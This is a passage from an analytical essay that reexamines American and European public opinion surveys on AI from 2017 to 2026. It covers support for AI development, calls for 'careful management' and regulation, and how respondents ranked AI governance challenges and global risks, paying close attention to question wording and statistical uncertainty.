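Zhang and Dafoe suggest that groups whose jobs are easier to automate may be less enthusiastic about AI. They cite an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) analysis, which found that women, people with little education and low-paid workers in rich countries hold jobs at higher risk of automation. All three groups were less supportive of developing AI in the Oxford survey. However, the regression doesn't include respondents' occupations or their risk of automation, so it can test the idea only indirectly.

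If fear for one's job drove opposition to developing AI, people with jobs should have been less supportive than the roughly half of Oxford respondents without one. In the regression, the two groups were about equally supportive, with a coefficient of 0.03 and a standard error of 0.05. Fear could still have mattered, since workers in secure jobs could balance out those in exposed ones, and people without jobs may worry about finding work. A better test, which anyone can run on the public Oxford data, would check whether the education gap in support is wider among people with jobs.

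The first Northeastern–Gallup survey offers some support for the idea. Blue-collar workers were less likely than white-collar workers to call AI's effect on their lives positive (73% against 87%), and more of them feared losing their own jobs to new technology. The results by age fit the idea less well. Adults aged 18 to 35 were the most positive about AI's effect on their lives (89%, compared with 71% of those aged 66 and over), but young workers were about as worried about their jobs as workers aged 51 to 65.

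The gap between men and women probably has causes beyond the threat of automation to jobs. Zhang and Dafoe cite research in which American women were also more likely than men to oppose nuclear power plants and fracking, and to consider genetically modified food unsafe, though none of these obviously threatens women's jobs. The differences by party and religion also have no clear link to automation.

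Exposure to automation may well contribute to the gaps by education and type of job, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. Interest in technology fits more of it. Among Wisconsin respondents, 62.5% of those who paid quite a bit or a lot of attention to science and technology news supported the use of AI, compared with 24.8% of those who paid little or none. That 38-point gap is larger than any demographic gap. The causation may run in either direction, because people who already like technology are more likely to read about it, and Calice and colleagues do not adjust the gap for education.

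### General feeling about AI in 2025 and 2026

In recent polls, by contrast, negative views of AI outnumber positive ones. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) found this in all five of the American surveys it compared, which were all from 2026 and used random samples.

The longest of these series comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center has published the answers since 2021:

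| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots such as ChatGPT spread. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, however, attitudes improved for two years before becoming less positive in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults in the latest survey believed that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

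Answers still depend heavily on question wording. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), 35% of Americans called AI a good thing and 44% a bad thing, but only 18% thought it was having a positive impact on the world and 49% thought its impact was negative.

Young adults were among the groups most favourable to AI in 2018, but are now at least as wary as older adults. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, up 24 points from 2021. The party pattern has also reversed, with Democrats now more wary than Republicans. Roser cites Pew figures showing that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

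People can support AI while considering it risky, so the gap between Oxford's 41% in support and Pew's 9% who are more excited than concerned does not show that support has collapsed. In 2020, respondents to the Wisconsin survey supported the use of AI by two to one, yet far more of them called it mostly or very risky for democratic society than mostly or very beneficial. If Pew had asked them its question, they might well have been more concerned than excited.

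Recent questions about the pace of AI development are closer to what Oxford asked, but they do not measure support either. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) takes its headline figure from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want development slowed but not stopped. Someone with that view could still answer "somewhat support" to the Oxford question.

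The samples also differ. Roser left out all polls from opt-in panels because they can be badly wrong. In his example, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% with a random sample. His rule would exclude both the Oxford and the Wisconsin surveys, although YouGov's matching makes them more reliable than an unadjusted opt-in poll.

Only a question repeated in the same words could measure the change properly. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, knew of no long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States. Pew's series comes closest, but it began in 2021, three years after the Oxford survey, and Pew later changed the question's original wording, which referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Even if the Oxford question were repeated exactly, people would now think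 of chatbots when they read "AI", whereas the 2018 respondents had just read about spam filters and translation.

In 2017, 74% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives in ten years. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 23% expected a positive effect on themselves over the next 20 years, while 31% expected a negative one. Part of the difference comes from the other answers, since 27% expected good and bad equally and 19% were not sure. Among those who chose positive or negative, 43% chose positive, which is still 31 points below the 2017 figure. Optimism has probably fallen, but the surveys' different time frames and answer choices make it impossible to tell by how much.

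## Careful management and government regulation

Americans in the Oxford survey were divided over whether to develop AI, but Zhang and Dafoe found that 82% agreed that AI, robots or both "require careful management", while only 6% disagreed. This is the survey's best-known finding, but whether it shows support for government regulation depends on what people were agreeing to.

The statement "Robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management" comes from a 2017 Eurobarometer, one of the European Commission's regular opinion surveys, which covered almost 28,000 people in the European Union (EU). Someone thinking only of factory robots could agree with it, so the European result is weak evidence of attitudes toward AI alone. Zhang and Dafoe separated the two technologies in a survey experiment, in which YouGov randomly showed each respondent a version of the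 statement about AI, robots or both. Respondents could agree or disagree, totally or partly, or answer "I don't know", but they had no neutral option.

| Technology in the statement | Respondents | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and robots | 656 | 81.5% | 5.4% | 13.1% |
| AI | 667 | 84.4% | 4.5% | 11.1% |
| Robots | 677 | 82.0% | 7.6% | 10.5% |

To test the differences, Zhang and Dafoe scored the answers from −2 for "totally disagree" to 2 for "totally agree". The AI group averaged 1.49, the robots group 0.09 less and the group asked about both technologies 0.03 less. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives a p-value of 0.146, which means chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in seven. With groups of this size, the percentages agreeing in two groups would have to differ by about 4 points to be distinguishable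 from chance. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of the wording, but a small effect remains possible.

The same respondents had distinguished clearly between AI and robotics when they ticked products that used each technology. Their answers about careful management were almost identical for both, which suggests that they were reacting to the words "careful management" more than to the technology. Earlier European results also suggest this. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reports that 91% of EU respondents agreed with the statement in 2012 and 89% in 2014, when it covered only robots.

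### The comparison with Europe

In the 2017 Eurobarometer, 88% agreed and 7% disagreed. The United States had the third-lowest agreement of the 29 countries that Zhang and Dafoe compared, above only Romania and Hungary. Americans were not more opposed to careful management, however. They were more likely to answer "don't know", by 12% to 5%. Among people who gave an opinion, agreement was

United States: 82 / (82 + 6) = 93%

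European Union: 88 / (88 + 7) = 93%

The United States moves ahead of nine EU countries on this measure. The calculation leaves out undecided respondents, who might have answered differently if pressed. If they had split evenly, 88% of Americans would still have agreed.

The difference in "don't know" answers may come from how the surveys offered that option. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) repeated the question in April and May 2024. Its interviewers spoke to most people face to face and recorded "don't know" only if the person volunteered it. The 2017 survey probably worked the same way. Oxford respondents, by contrast, saw "I don't know" on the screen beside the other answers.

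American agreement has since risen. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues report in *Preliminary Survey Results* that 91% of 4,000 Americans agreed in early 2023, when YouGov asked about AI alone. They give the 2018 figure as 83% rather than 82%, which looks like rounding, since the three groups in the experiment average about 82.6%. "Don't know" answers fell by 6 points over the same period, so most of the 8-point rise may come from undecided people making up their minds. The share who "totally" agreed rose more, from 52% to 71%.

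In Europe, agreement was 88% in 2017. Dreksler and colleagues found 92% agreement in ten European countries in 2023, but the 2024 Eurobarometer found 84%, with 12% disagreeing. The 2023 survey ran online, asked about AI alone and included the United Kingdom, while the Eurobarometer asked about robots and AI in the 27 member states. A change of a few points may reflect the method as much as public opinion. The American trend is more reliable because YouGov carried out both American surveys in much the same way.

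### From careful management to regulation

The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the 2024 Eurobarometer, states that 84% of Europeans think AI requires careful management "to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace". However, the statement they agreed with in the survey did not mention privacy, transparency or the workplace.

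Reading the American 82% as support for regulation adds something to the answers in a similar way. Zhang and Dafoe come close to doing so in their 2020 paper, where they liken their results to other research suggesting that Americans "feel that AI should be regulated" but are unsure who should do it. The inference requires four assumptions:

1. People who agreed were expressing a view, and would not have agreed with any statement put to them.
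2. Their view sets them apart from people who would rather leave AI alone.
3. By "management" they meant government rules, and more of them than already existed.
4. They would still want those rules if the rules had a cost.

The first assumption is in doubt because of acquiescence. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this kind of question "invites consent". The Oxford survey did not include an opposing statement, such as "AI can safely be left to develop without oversight", which could have helped detect the problem by showing whether people who agreed with the first statement rejected the second.

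In the Wisconsin survey, Calice and colleagues found that 80.6% of respondents agreed that companies use too much data about people's online activity without their knowledge, but only 59.0% disagreed that technology companies give citizens enough control over their data. The two statements are not exact opposites, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, may explain only part of the 22-point gap.

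The same answers put a ceiling on the most extreme form of acquiescence. Only 19.8% agreed that companies give citizens enough control, so no more than about a fifth of the Wisconsin respondents can have agreed with everything. Suppose that 20% of Oxford respondents were people of this kind. Without them, 62 points of agreement remain against 6 of disagreement, and 91% of those with an opinion still agree. (This does not allow for people who merely lean toward agreement, and the Oxford survey, with no neutral option, may have pushed more of them to agree.)

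The 2024 Eurobarometer provides two more reasons to think that acquiescence is not the main explanation. Survey researchers usually find it strongest among people with little education, but agreement that AI and robots need careful management rose with years of schooling. And Finns agreed more than any other nation (97%), but only 32% of them agreed with another statement in the same list, that robots and AI can be used to make accurate decisions in the workplace.

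A more serious problem is that almost nobody could disagree that AI requires careful management. To disagree, a person has to believe that AI needs no management or that careless management is enough. Most people would also agree that airports and pension funds require careful management, and their agreement would not show whether the current rules are too weak. People who want the government to stay out of AI can "totally agree" with the statement, and so can people who want AI banned.

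The Oxford figures show that the statement on careful management does little to separate supporters of developing AI from opponents. Only 6% of respondents disagreed with the statement, while 41% supported developing AI. Even if everyone who disagreed was a supporter, 85% of supporters (35 of the 41 points) would not have objected to careful management. By contrast, respondents to the 2024 Eurobarometer split over a statement that reasonable people could accept or reject, with 48% agreeing and 43% disagreeing that robots and AI should be used more widely outside the workplace.

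The statement also does not specify who should do the managing. Respondents may have been thinking of government inspectors, companies testing their own products, or employers training their staff. In a 2018 Brookings poll that Zhang and Dafoe cite, half of Americans did not know or would not say who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed. Respondents may also have thought that existing law was careful enough, since the question was not whether AI needs more management than it already has.

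The statement also doesn't mention cost, which can change answers a great deal. According to api.store's *Special Eurobarometer 503*, a European survey on digital technology, almost eight in ten respondents wanted to require manufacturers to make digital devices easier to repair, but only four in ten did if that meant higher prices. The European Commission based the survey on 27,498 face-to-face interviews in December 2019, so chance cannot explain a drop that large. Support for managing AI might fall less than support for repairable devices did, but the Oxford question cannot show whether it would.

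Zhang and Dafoe varied only the technology in their question. Varying who should manage AI, or whether careful management would delay new products, would have tested more directly whether support for careful management meant support for government regulation. Some respondents could have read that "the federal government" should manage AI carefully, others that "the companies that develop it" should, and others that the government should do so "even if new products take longer to arrive". Zhang and Dafoe's result is good evidence that few Americans rejected caution about AI in principle, but evidence about regulation has to come from questions that mention it.

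### Regulation, research money and tax breaks

In the first Northeastern–Gallup survey, conducted in autumn 2017, 70% of adults agreed or strongly agreed that the federal government should do more to regulate companies that use AI, so that consumers' personal data stays private. Unlike the Oxford statement, this one specified who should regulate, whom they should regulate, and that regulation should increase. Majorities of both parties agreed (76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans), and support was somewhat higher among people over 50 than among younger adults.

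The question also includes a popular reason for regulating, which makes the 70% difficult to interpret. Respondents could not accept the regulation and reject its purpose, or the reverse. Someone with no particular view of AI might agree out of concern for privacy, which was widespread, as the Wisconsin answers about personal data show. A recent data breach may have added to that concern. On 7 September 2017, eight days before the fieldwork began, the credit-reporting company Equifax announced that hackers had obtained the personal details of about 143 million Americans. The result is strong evidence of support for privacy rules that would cover companies using AI, but weaker evidence of support for rules that protect people from other harms, such as those on self-driving cars or AI in hiring.

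Acquiescence could have raised this result too, but two other proposals in the same format provide a check:

| Proposed federal action | Agree or strongly agree |
|---|---|
| Do more to regulate companies using AI, to protect personal information and privacy | 70% |
| Provide more funding for university research on AI | 36% |
| Give tax breaks to companies that research and develop AI | 26% |

Only 26% agreed with tax breaks, so at most 26% can have agreed with all three proposals regardless of content. At least 44% of adults therefore backed regulation but not tax breaks. They make up a majority, at least 59%, of the 74% who did not agree with tax breaks.

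Northeastern University and Gallup published only the share of Americans who agreed with research funding and tax breaks. The rest may include many people with no firm view, so the low figures do not show that most Americans opposed these policies. They also do not show that people disliked AI research, since 53.3% in the Wisconsin survey supported it when the statement did not specify who would pay. The surveys differ in other ways, but reluctance to spend public money or to give tax breaks to companies of any kind could explain much of the gap. In large cities, where many of the universities that would receive the money are located, 41% wanted more funding for university research and 27% wanted the tax breaks, compared with 23% and 16% in rural areas.

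Together, the three results suggest that Americans saw government more as a check on companies using AI than as a sponsor of the technology. The results do not show how much regulation people wanted, because someone who wanted one new law on data breaches would have given the same answer as someone who wanted the government to license every AI system.

The Wisconsin survey had no comparable question about regulating AI. Its nearest equivalent concerned science in general, and 64.6% agreed that the public should have a say in how society applies scientific research and technology, while 10.4% disagreed. About 28% thought scientists should be able to conduct their research without consulting the public, and 45.8% disagreed. Someone could consistently agree with both statements, since the first concerns how research is applied and the second how it is conducted. Even so, the low agreement with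 the second makes it unlikely that most of the 64.6% came from a tendency to agree with any survey statement.

People can also want a public say without wanting regulation. They could have a say through elections, citizens' panels or their purchases, while a regulator made up of technical experts might give them very little influence. The result mainly counts against leaving decisions to specialists, and only 22.3% agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public.

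### Recent questions that name a policy or a cost

In the 2024 Eurobarometer, people who had agreed that AI needs careful management also answered a question about specific workplace rules. Majorities considered each rule important, including protecting workers' privacy (82%), banning fully automated decisions (74%) and limiting the automated monitoring of employees (72%). These answers, rather than the 84% agreement on careful management, show that Europeans supported the kind of rules the Commission's press release describes. However, the question mentioned no drawbacks, and it described the rules as a way of "addressing risks and maximizing the benefits" of technology, which few people would oppose.

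American polls have since asked people to weigh AI safety rules against faster development. The clearest example is a Gallup survey from spring 2025, carried out with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation concerned with American technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% wanted it to put speed first even if that meant fewer rules.

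This 80% supports the case for regulation far better than the Oxford survey's 82%, although the numbers are similar. The question specified the government as the manager and slower development as the downside, and respondents had to choose between two positions rather than simply agree with one. However, "maintain" suggests keeping existing rules, which is easier to support than passing new ones. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so concern about privacy may again account for part of the result. Slower development also matters little to someone who is in no hurry for better AI, so a question about higher prices or lost jobs would be a harder test.

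Respondents to the Axios Harris 100 Poll, also from 2025, faced a similar choice that did not mention government. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that 77% thought companies should get AI right even if progress is slower, while 23% preferred rapid advances. These shares add up to 100%, so undecided people apparently had to choose one of the two answers. The poll shows a preference for care over speed, but it does not show support for regulation, because someone could choose the cautious answer and still trust companies to slow down on their own.

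Survey questions that raise one consideration at a time remain hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked Americans about AI that matches or exceeds human experts. Majorities accepted the benefits of such AI as good reasons to develop it and the risks as good reasons not to, so advocates on either side could accurately quote the half of the result that supports them.

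Opinions about the pace of AI are not policy preferences either. In 2026, 64% of Americans told the Associated Press and NORC that AI is developing too fast, but they were not choosing a law to slow it down. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which is not necessarily a complaint.

Support for limits on AI development weakens when people consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, after considering this threat, 33% of respondents preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, up 14 points from when they first answered the question. Half still preferred limits on AI development in the United States. The shift probably overstates any lasting change of mind, because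 respondents had just heard an argument for speed and may have forgotten it by the following week.

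## Which AI problems people thought most important

Zhang and Dafoe asked the Oxford respondents about 13 specific problems, which they called AI governance challenges. Surveillance, data privacy, fake content online and cyber attacks ranked highest, but most respondents considered every problem important.

### The 13 challenges

Each respondent read about five of the 13 challenges, one at a time, in random order. A typical description named a goal, such as "Protect data privacy", and then explained in a few sentences how AI could cause trouble. Respondents answered three questions about each challenge:

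1. How likely was it to affect large numbers of people in the United States within 10 years?
2. How likely was it to affect large numbers of people around the world within 10 years?
3. How important was it, over the next 10 years, for technology companies and governments to manage it carefully?

The likelihood questions offered seven ranges, from "less than 5%" to "more than 95%", and Zhang and Dafoe scored each answer as the midpoint of its range. They scored importance from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important"). The table follows the order in the report's appendix, which is based on importance multiplied by likelihood in the United States.

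| Challenge | Likelihood, US | Likelihood, world | Importance (0–3) | "Very important" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties | 69% | 71% | 2.56 | 58.5% |
| Data privacy | 67% | 69% | 2.62 | 63.7% |
| Digital manipulation (fake and harmful content online) | 69% | 71% | 2.53 | 57.7% |
| Cyber attacks using AI | 66% | 69% | 2.59 | 62.1% |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 62% | 61% | 2.56 | 58.7% |
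| Technological unemployment | 62% | 65% | 2.50 | 54.1% |
| Value alignment (AI that is safe and respects human values) | 60% | 64% | 2.55 | 56.5% |
| Accuracy and transparency in disease diagnosis | 60% | 63% | 2.52 | 55.6% |
| US–China arms race | 60% | 63% | 2.52 | 55.9% |
| Bias in hiring | 60% | 62% | 2.54 | 56.9% |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 62% | 2.58 | 58.3% |
| Bias in criminal justice | 56% | 58% | 2.53 | 56.1% |
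| Critical AI systems failure | 55% | 58% | 2.47 | 52.6% |

Likelihood largely decides the order in this kind of ranking because it varies much more than importance, although Zhang and Dafoe describe the ranking as giving the two equal weight. In the United States, the highest likelihood is 26% above the lowest, compared with a 6% gap for importance. On importance alone, digital manipulation falls from third place to joint eighth and autonomous weapons rise from eleventh to third. Data privacy, cyber attacks and surveillance are in the top four on both measures, although surveillance ties with autonomous vehicles for fourth in importance.

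Zhang and Dafoe note that the media widely covered the top four problems around the time of the survey, so the likelihood scores may partly reflect what respondents had recently read.

Respondents thought most challenges slightly more likely to affect large numbers of people worldwide than in the United States. Anything that affects large numbers of Americans also affects large numbers of people worldwide, so a consistent respondent has to rate the worldwide likelihood at least as high, whether or not they feel safer at home. Only the gap for autonomous weapons, 7.6 percentage points, is large enough to suggest that people pictured a problem mainly for other countries.

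### A narrow band

The importance scores range from 2.47 to 2.62 on a scale from 0 to 3, a spread of 5% of the scale. Zhang and Dafoe's conference paper plots them on an axis from 2.45 to 2.65, which makes the differences look large. On an axis from 0 to 3, the 13 points would lie almost in a straight line.

Replacing "don't know" answers with the overall average pulls every challenge's score toward the middle, but this explains only a small part of the narrow range. Among people who gave a rating, the scores still run only from 2.46 to 2.63.

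Judging by the published answer counts, two challenges have to differ by about 0.08 before the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and weighting would raise that figure somewhat. Data privacy was therefore clearly ahead of critical AI systems failure, but its 0.03 lead over cyber attacks could easily be due to chance. The 13 challenges also form 78 pairs, so about four pairs would have passed a conventional significance test even if respondents had considered all the challenges equally important.

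The likelihood scores separate the challenges better. A difference of about 3 points in these scores is hard to attribute to chance, and the top four challenges all scored at least 3.9 points higher than the rest. The survey is good evidence that Americans expected these four problems to affect more people soon, but much weaker evidence that they wanted companies and governments to deal with them first.

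More than half of respondents chose "very important" for every challenge. They could give that answer all five times, so they did not have to put one problem ahead of another for money or attention. In the Wisconsin group's follow-up to its 2020 survey (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), respondents instead picked the five most important principles for AI research from a longer list. Safety, transparency and accountability were among the most often chosen. A similar limit on the Oxford list would have shown priorities more directly and might have spread the importance scores out.

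The wording of the goals also makes the scores hard to compare. Most of the 13 goals are to prevent or reduce a harm, but the one for technological unemployment is to "guarantee a good standard of living" for people who lose their jobs to automation, and the one for autonomous weapons is to ban them. Someone very worried about job losses but opposed to a guaranteed living standard might have given unemployment a low score.

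### Why a disaster scored below a smaller harm

Critical AI systems failure came last in importance, with a score of 2.47. In the survey's description, failures of AI in the military or in infrastructure such as power grids "could cause 10 percent or more of all humans to die", which in 2018 meant more than 750 million people. Value alignment, whose description mentioned AI systems that act against their users' values, "such as physically harming people", scored 2.55.

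The gap may be due to chance. Among people who gave a rating it is 0.09, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 30, even before allowing for weighting, which is weak evidence for one pair out of 78. The shares who answered "very important" (56.5% and 52.6%) are also within the margin of error of each other. Still, the possible death of a tenth of humanity clearly did not score far higher than harm to individual users, though one would expect it to.

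Zhang and Dafoe suggest that respondents took probability into account. On this reading, people knew that a critical failure would be much worse, but they marked it down because they thought it unlikely. Importance would then be roughly

importance = likelihood × severity

The respondents' own likelihood estimates fit this poorly. On average, they gave critical failure a 55% chance of affecting large numbers of Americans within 10 years and value alignment a 60% chance. With those figures, the two challenges are equally important only if poor value alignment would be 92% as harmful as critical failure (0.55 / 0.60), which hardly anyone can have believed.

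Zhang and Dafoe could reply that respondents rated how likely the challenge was to "impact large numbers of people", with no mention of deaths. A hospital network or power grid that failed for a week would have that impact without killing a tenth of humanity. A respondent could therefore answer 55% and still think a disaster that deadly was almost impossible. The survey did not measure how likely people thought the deaths were, so Zhang and Dafoe's explanation remains possible.

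If people discounted unlikely problems, importance should rise with likelihood across the whole list, but it does so only weakly. The correlation between importance and likelihood in the United States is 0.42, which could easily be chance with 13 challenges, and it drops to 0.26 without critical failure. Autonomous weapons fit the explanation worst. Respondents gave them the same likelihood of affecting Americans as critical failure (55%), but rated their importance at 2.58, the third-highest score. The worldwide likelihoods, 62% for autonomous weapons and 58% for critical failure, are too close to explain much of the difference in importance.

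Wording is another possible explanation. The goal for value alignment was to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", which almost everyone wants. "Prevent critical AI systems failures" sounds more like an engineering problem, and the description mentions the deaths only at the end, as something that "some worry" about. People who read the goal and skimmed the rest would have compared a broad promise of safety with a technical fault.

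Others may have read to the end and not believed it, since a warning about the death of a tenth of humanity can seem like scaremongering. Few such people would be needed, because the average falls by 0.08 if fewer than 3 in 100 respondents move from "very important" to "not at all important". The answers are consistent with this explanation, as 10.9% considered critical failure "not too" or "not at all" important, the highest share for any challenge. Autonomous weapons again weaken the explanation, because slightly more people gave them less than a 20% chance of affecting Americans (16.6%, against 14.9% for critical failure), yet this did not lower their importance rating.

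Wording probably explains more of the result than probability does, but a survey experiment would be needed to settle it. Half of the respondents could read the original description of critical failure, and the other half the same text with "many deaths" in place of a tenth of humanity. Equal scores would mean that people were not responding to the size of the disaster. About 256 of the 2,000 respondents should have rated both value alignment and critical failure, so the existing data allow a partial check of whether the same people rated critical failure lower.

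### Age and technical training

People differed from one another far more than the challenges did. Roughly 85% of the oldest respondents called each challenge "very important", compared with 40% of those under 38. To separate age from other traits, Zhang and Dafoe ran a regression on all 10,000 ratings (five from each person), which in outline is

importance = a + b × (trait) + c × (challenge) + d × (trait × challenge)

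The last term lets a trait matter more for one challenge than for another. Compared with adults under 38, people aged 54 to 72 scored 0.35 higher and people aged 73 and older scored 0.44 higher. The 0.44 difference is nearly three times the gap between the top and bottom challenges. People with a degree in computer science or engineering scored 0.35 lower than people without one, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way because few respondents had such a degree.

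These coefficients apply only to bias in hiring, the regression's baseline challenge. The figures for the other challenges also depend on d, which the published table omits. However, Zhang and Dafoe's chart of answers by group shows that older people were more concerned about nearly all of the challenges, and that people with computing or engineering degrees were less concerned about all of them.

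Zhang and Dafoe suggest that these differences might explain why older people were less supportive of developing AI, since they took the problems more seriously, and why people with technical degrees were more supportive, since they took them less seriously. The two regressions do not match well enough to support this explanation. If concern drove opposition, the oldest respondents should have been the least supportive. But support was already lower among people aged 38 to 53 and fell no further with age, while concern about the problems rose mainly after 53.

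The explanation does not fit technical training any better. Experience in computing went with more support for AI (a coefficient of 0.30) but had almost no relation to concern (−0.01). People with a technical degree were less concerned (−0.35) but hardly more supportive (0.05). Most people with computing experience had no such degree, so their support for AI cannot have come from worrying less about its problems.

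Older respondents may also rate public problems of every kind as more important. The 13 challenges cannot be used to test this because they all concern AI, but anyone could use the public data to check whether the same people gave higher scores to the natural disasters and wars in the survey's question on global risks.

The Wisconsin survey only partly supports these patterns. Calice and colleagues asked how risky AI was for democratic society, and 32.9% of people aged 65 and over answered "mostly" or "very" risky, hardly more than the 30.9% of those aged 18 to 25. People who did well on the factual quiz were slightly more likely to give one of those answers (36.0%) than those who did badly (29.7%).

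A degree and a good quiz score may reflect different kinds of knowledge. The quiz included questions on biased hiring systems and police use of AI in particular neighbourhoods, so people who had followed the criticism of AI had an advantage. An engineering degree is more likely to teach people how such systems work and may lead to a job building them. In their review of later research, Dreksler and colleagues similarly conclude that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic but can be more worried about certain risks.

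Older people were more concerned than younger people in 2018, but this pattern has since reversed. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society. Of those aged 18 to 25, 57.4% chose one of the two highest of five answers, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 and over. The question no longer specified democratic society, and a different company supplied the sample.

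### AI among 15 global risks

At the start of the Oxford survey, respondents rated five of 15 global risks. Zhang and Dafoe took the list from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2018* and simplified the descriptions. They defined a global risk as an uncertain event that could seriously harm at least 10% of the world's population. Respondents estimated how likely each risk was to occur within 10 years and rated the impact it would have on several countries or industries from 0 ("minimal") to 4 ("catastrophic").

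| Global risk | Likelihood | Impact (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Extreme weather events | 65% | 2.73 |
| Conflict between major countries | 60% | 2.68 |
| Terrorist attacks | 60% | 2.62 |
| Large-scale involuntary migration | 57% | 2.65 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Global recession | 56% | 2.61 |
| Failure of regional or global governance | 55% | 2.46 |
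| Water crises | 54% | 2.90 |
| Food crises | 52% | 2.76 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |

Respondents rated AI and synthetic biology as the least likely risks, in a tie, and gave AI the second-lowest average impact, just above failure to address climate change. The same share (14.6%) expected a "catastrophic" impact from AI as from a global recession. AI's average was lower because 22.4% expected it to have a minimal or minor impact, compared with 8.7% for a recession.

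One of Zhang and Dafoe's two interpretations is that the average American did not see AI as a serious global risk. They contrast this with experts who consider unsafe AI a significant danger, and suggest that the gap is a reason to educate the public. But the World Economic Forum's survey of nearly 1,000 experts for the same report provides little evidence of a gap. Those experts also rated harm from new technologies, including AI, as less likely and less damaging than most other risks, as Zhang and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote.

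The other interpretation is that Americans worried about advanced AI in the long run but did not expect the harm within 10 years. In support, Zhang and Dafoe point out that about a third of respondents later said that machines able to outperform people at almost all tasks would be bad for humanity. (They also derive from the 45% an implied risk of 80% if such machines arrive within the decade, which assumes that no other kind of AI could cause a global disaster.)

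The long-run interpretation is plausible, but the low ranking may also come from the description, which defined the risk as consequences of AI that cause "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment" and gave no example. When the same people later read about specific AI problems, they rated every one as more likely. Critical AI systems failure, whose description included a warning of mass death, received a likelihood of 58% worldwide, compared with 45% for harmful consequences of AI in general. Such a disaster would be a harmful consequence of AI, so it cannot be more likely than harmful consequences in general. The questions set different thresholds for harm, which may account for part of the difference, but people also tend to find a danger more likely when it is described in detail.

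The percentages are not reliable as forecasts. Together, they imply that about eight of the 15 risks would each seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population within 10 years. One explanation Zhang and Dafoe suggest is that respondents tended to choose the middle option, 40–60%. A risk could also rank low without being remote. Infectious disease came twelfth in likelihood less than two years before the Covid-19 pandemic.

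### Worrying uses of AI in the Wisconsin survey

In early 2020, Calice and colleagues asked about ten specific uses of AI instead of broad policy problems. Respondents had five choices, from "not at all concerned" to "very concerned". The table combines the top two choices, "concerned" and "very concerned".

| Use of AI | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Foreign countries spreading false information about election candidates | 55.8% |
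| Posting misleading information on social media | 55.0% |
| Businesses replacing people in manufacturing and service jobs | 53.1% |
| Law enforcement classifying citizens as potential criminals | 50.4% |
| Insurers predicting whether a person will develop depression | 48.2% |
| Government collecting data on all Americans to find possible terrorists | 42.1% |
| Employers screening job candidates | 41.4% |
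| Makers of smart assistants sharing recordings to help criminal investigations | 40.7% |
| DNA testing companies sharing genetic data to help solve crimes | 40.0% |
| Computer scientists detecting sexual orientation from photos | 34.7% |

The answers span 21 percentage points, about twice the spread of the "very important" answers in the Oxford survey. The wider spread is probably due partly to asking about concrete uses and offering answer choices that let people express moderate concern. The top two uses overlap and are less than a point apart, so disinformation in general was a clearer top concern than foreign interference. The survey ran during the presidential primaries, and 65.5% of respondents were at least somewhat aware that Russian agents had used automated accounts to spread misinformation in the United States.

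Respondents in both surveys took online disinformation seriously, but the results on jobs differed. Replacing workers ranked third of ten in the Wisconsin survey, while technological unemployment ranked second to last in importance in the Oxford survey. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the Wisconsin respondents rated the loss of jobs and the Oxford respondents rated a guarantee for people who lose them.

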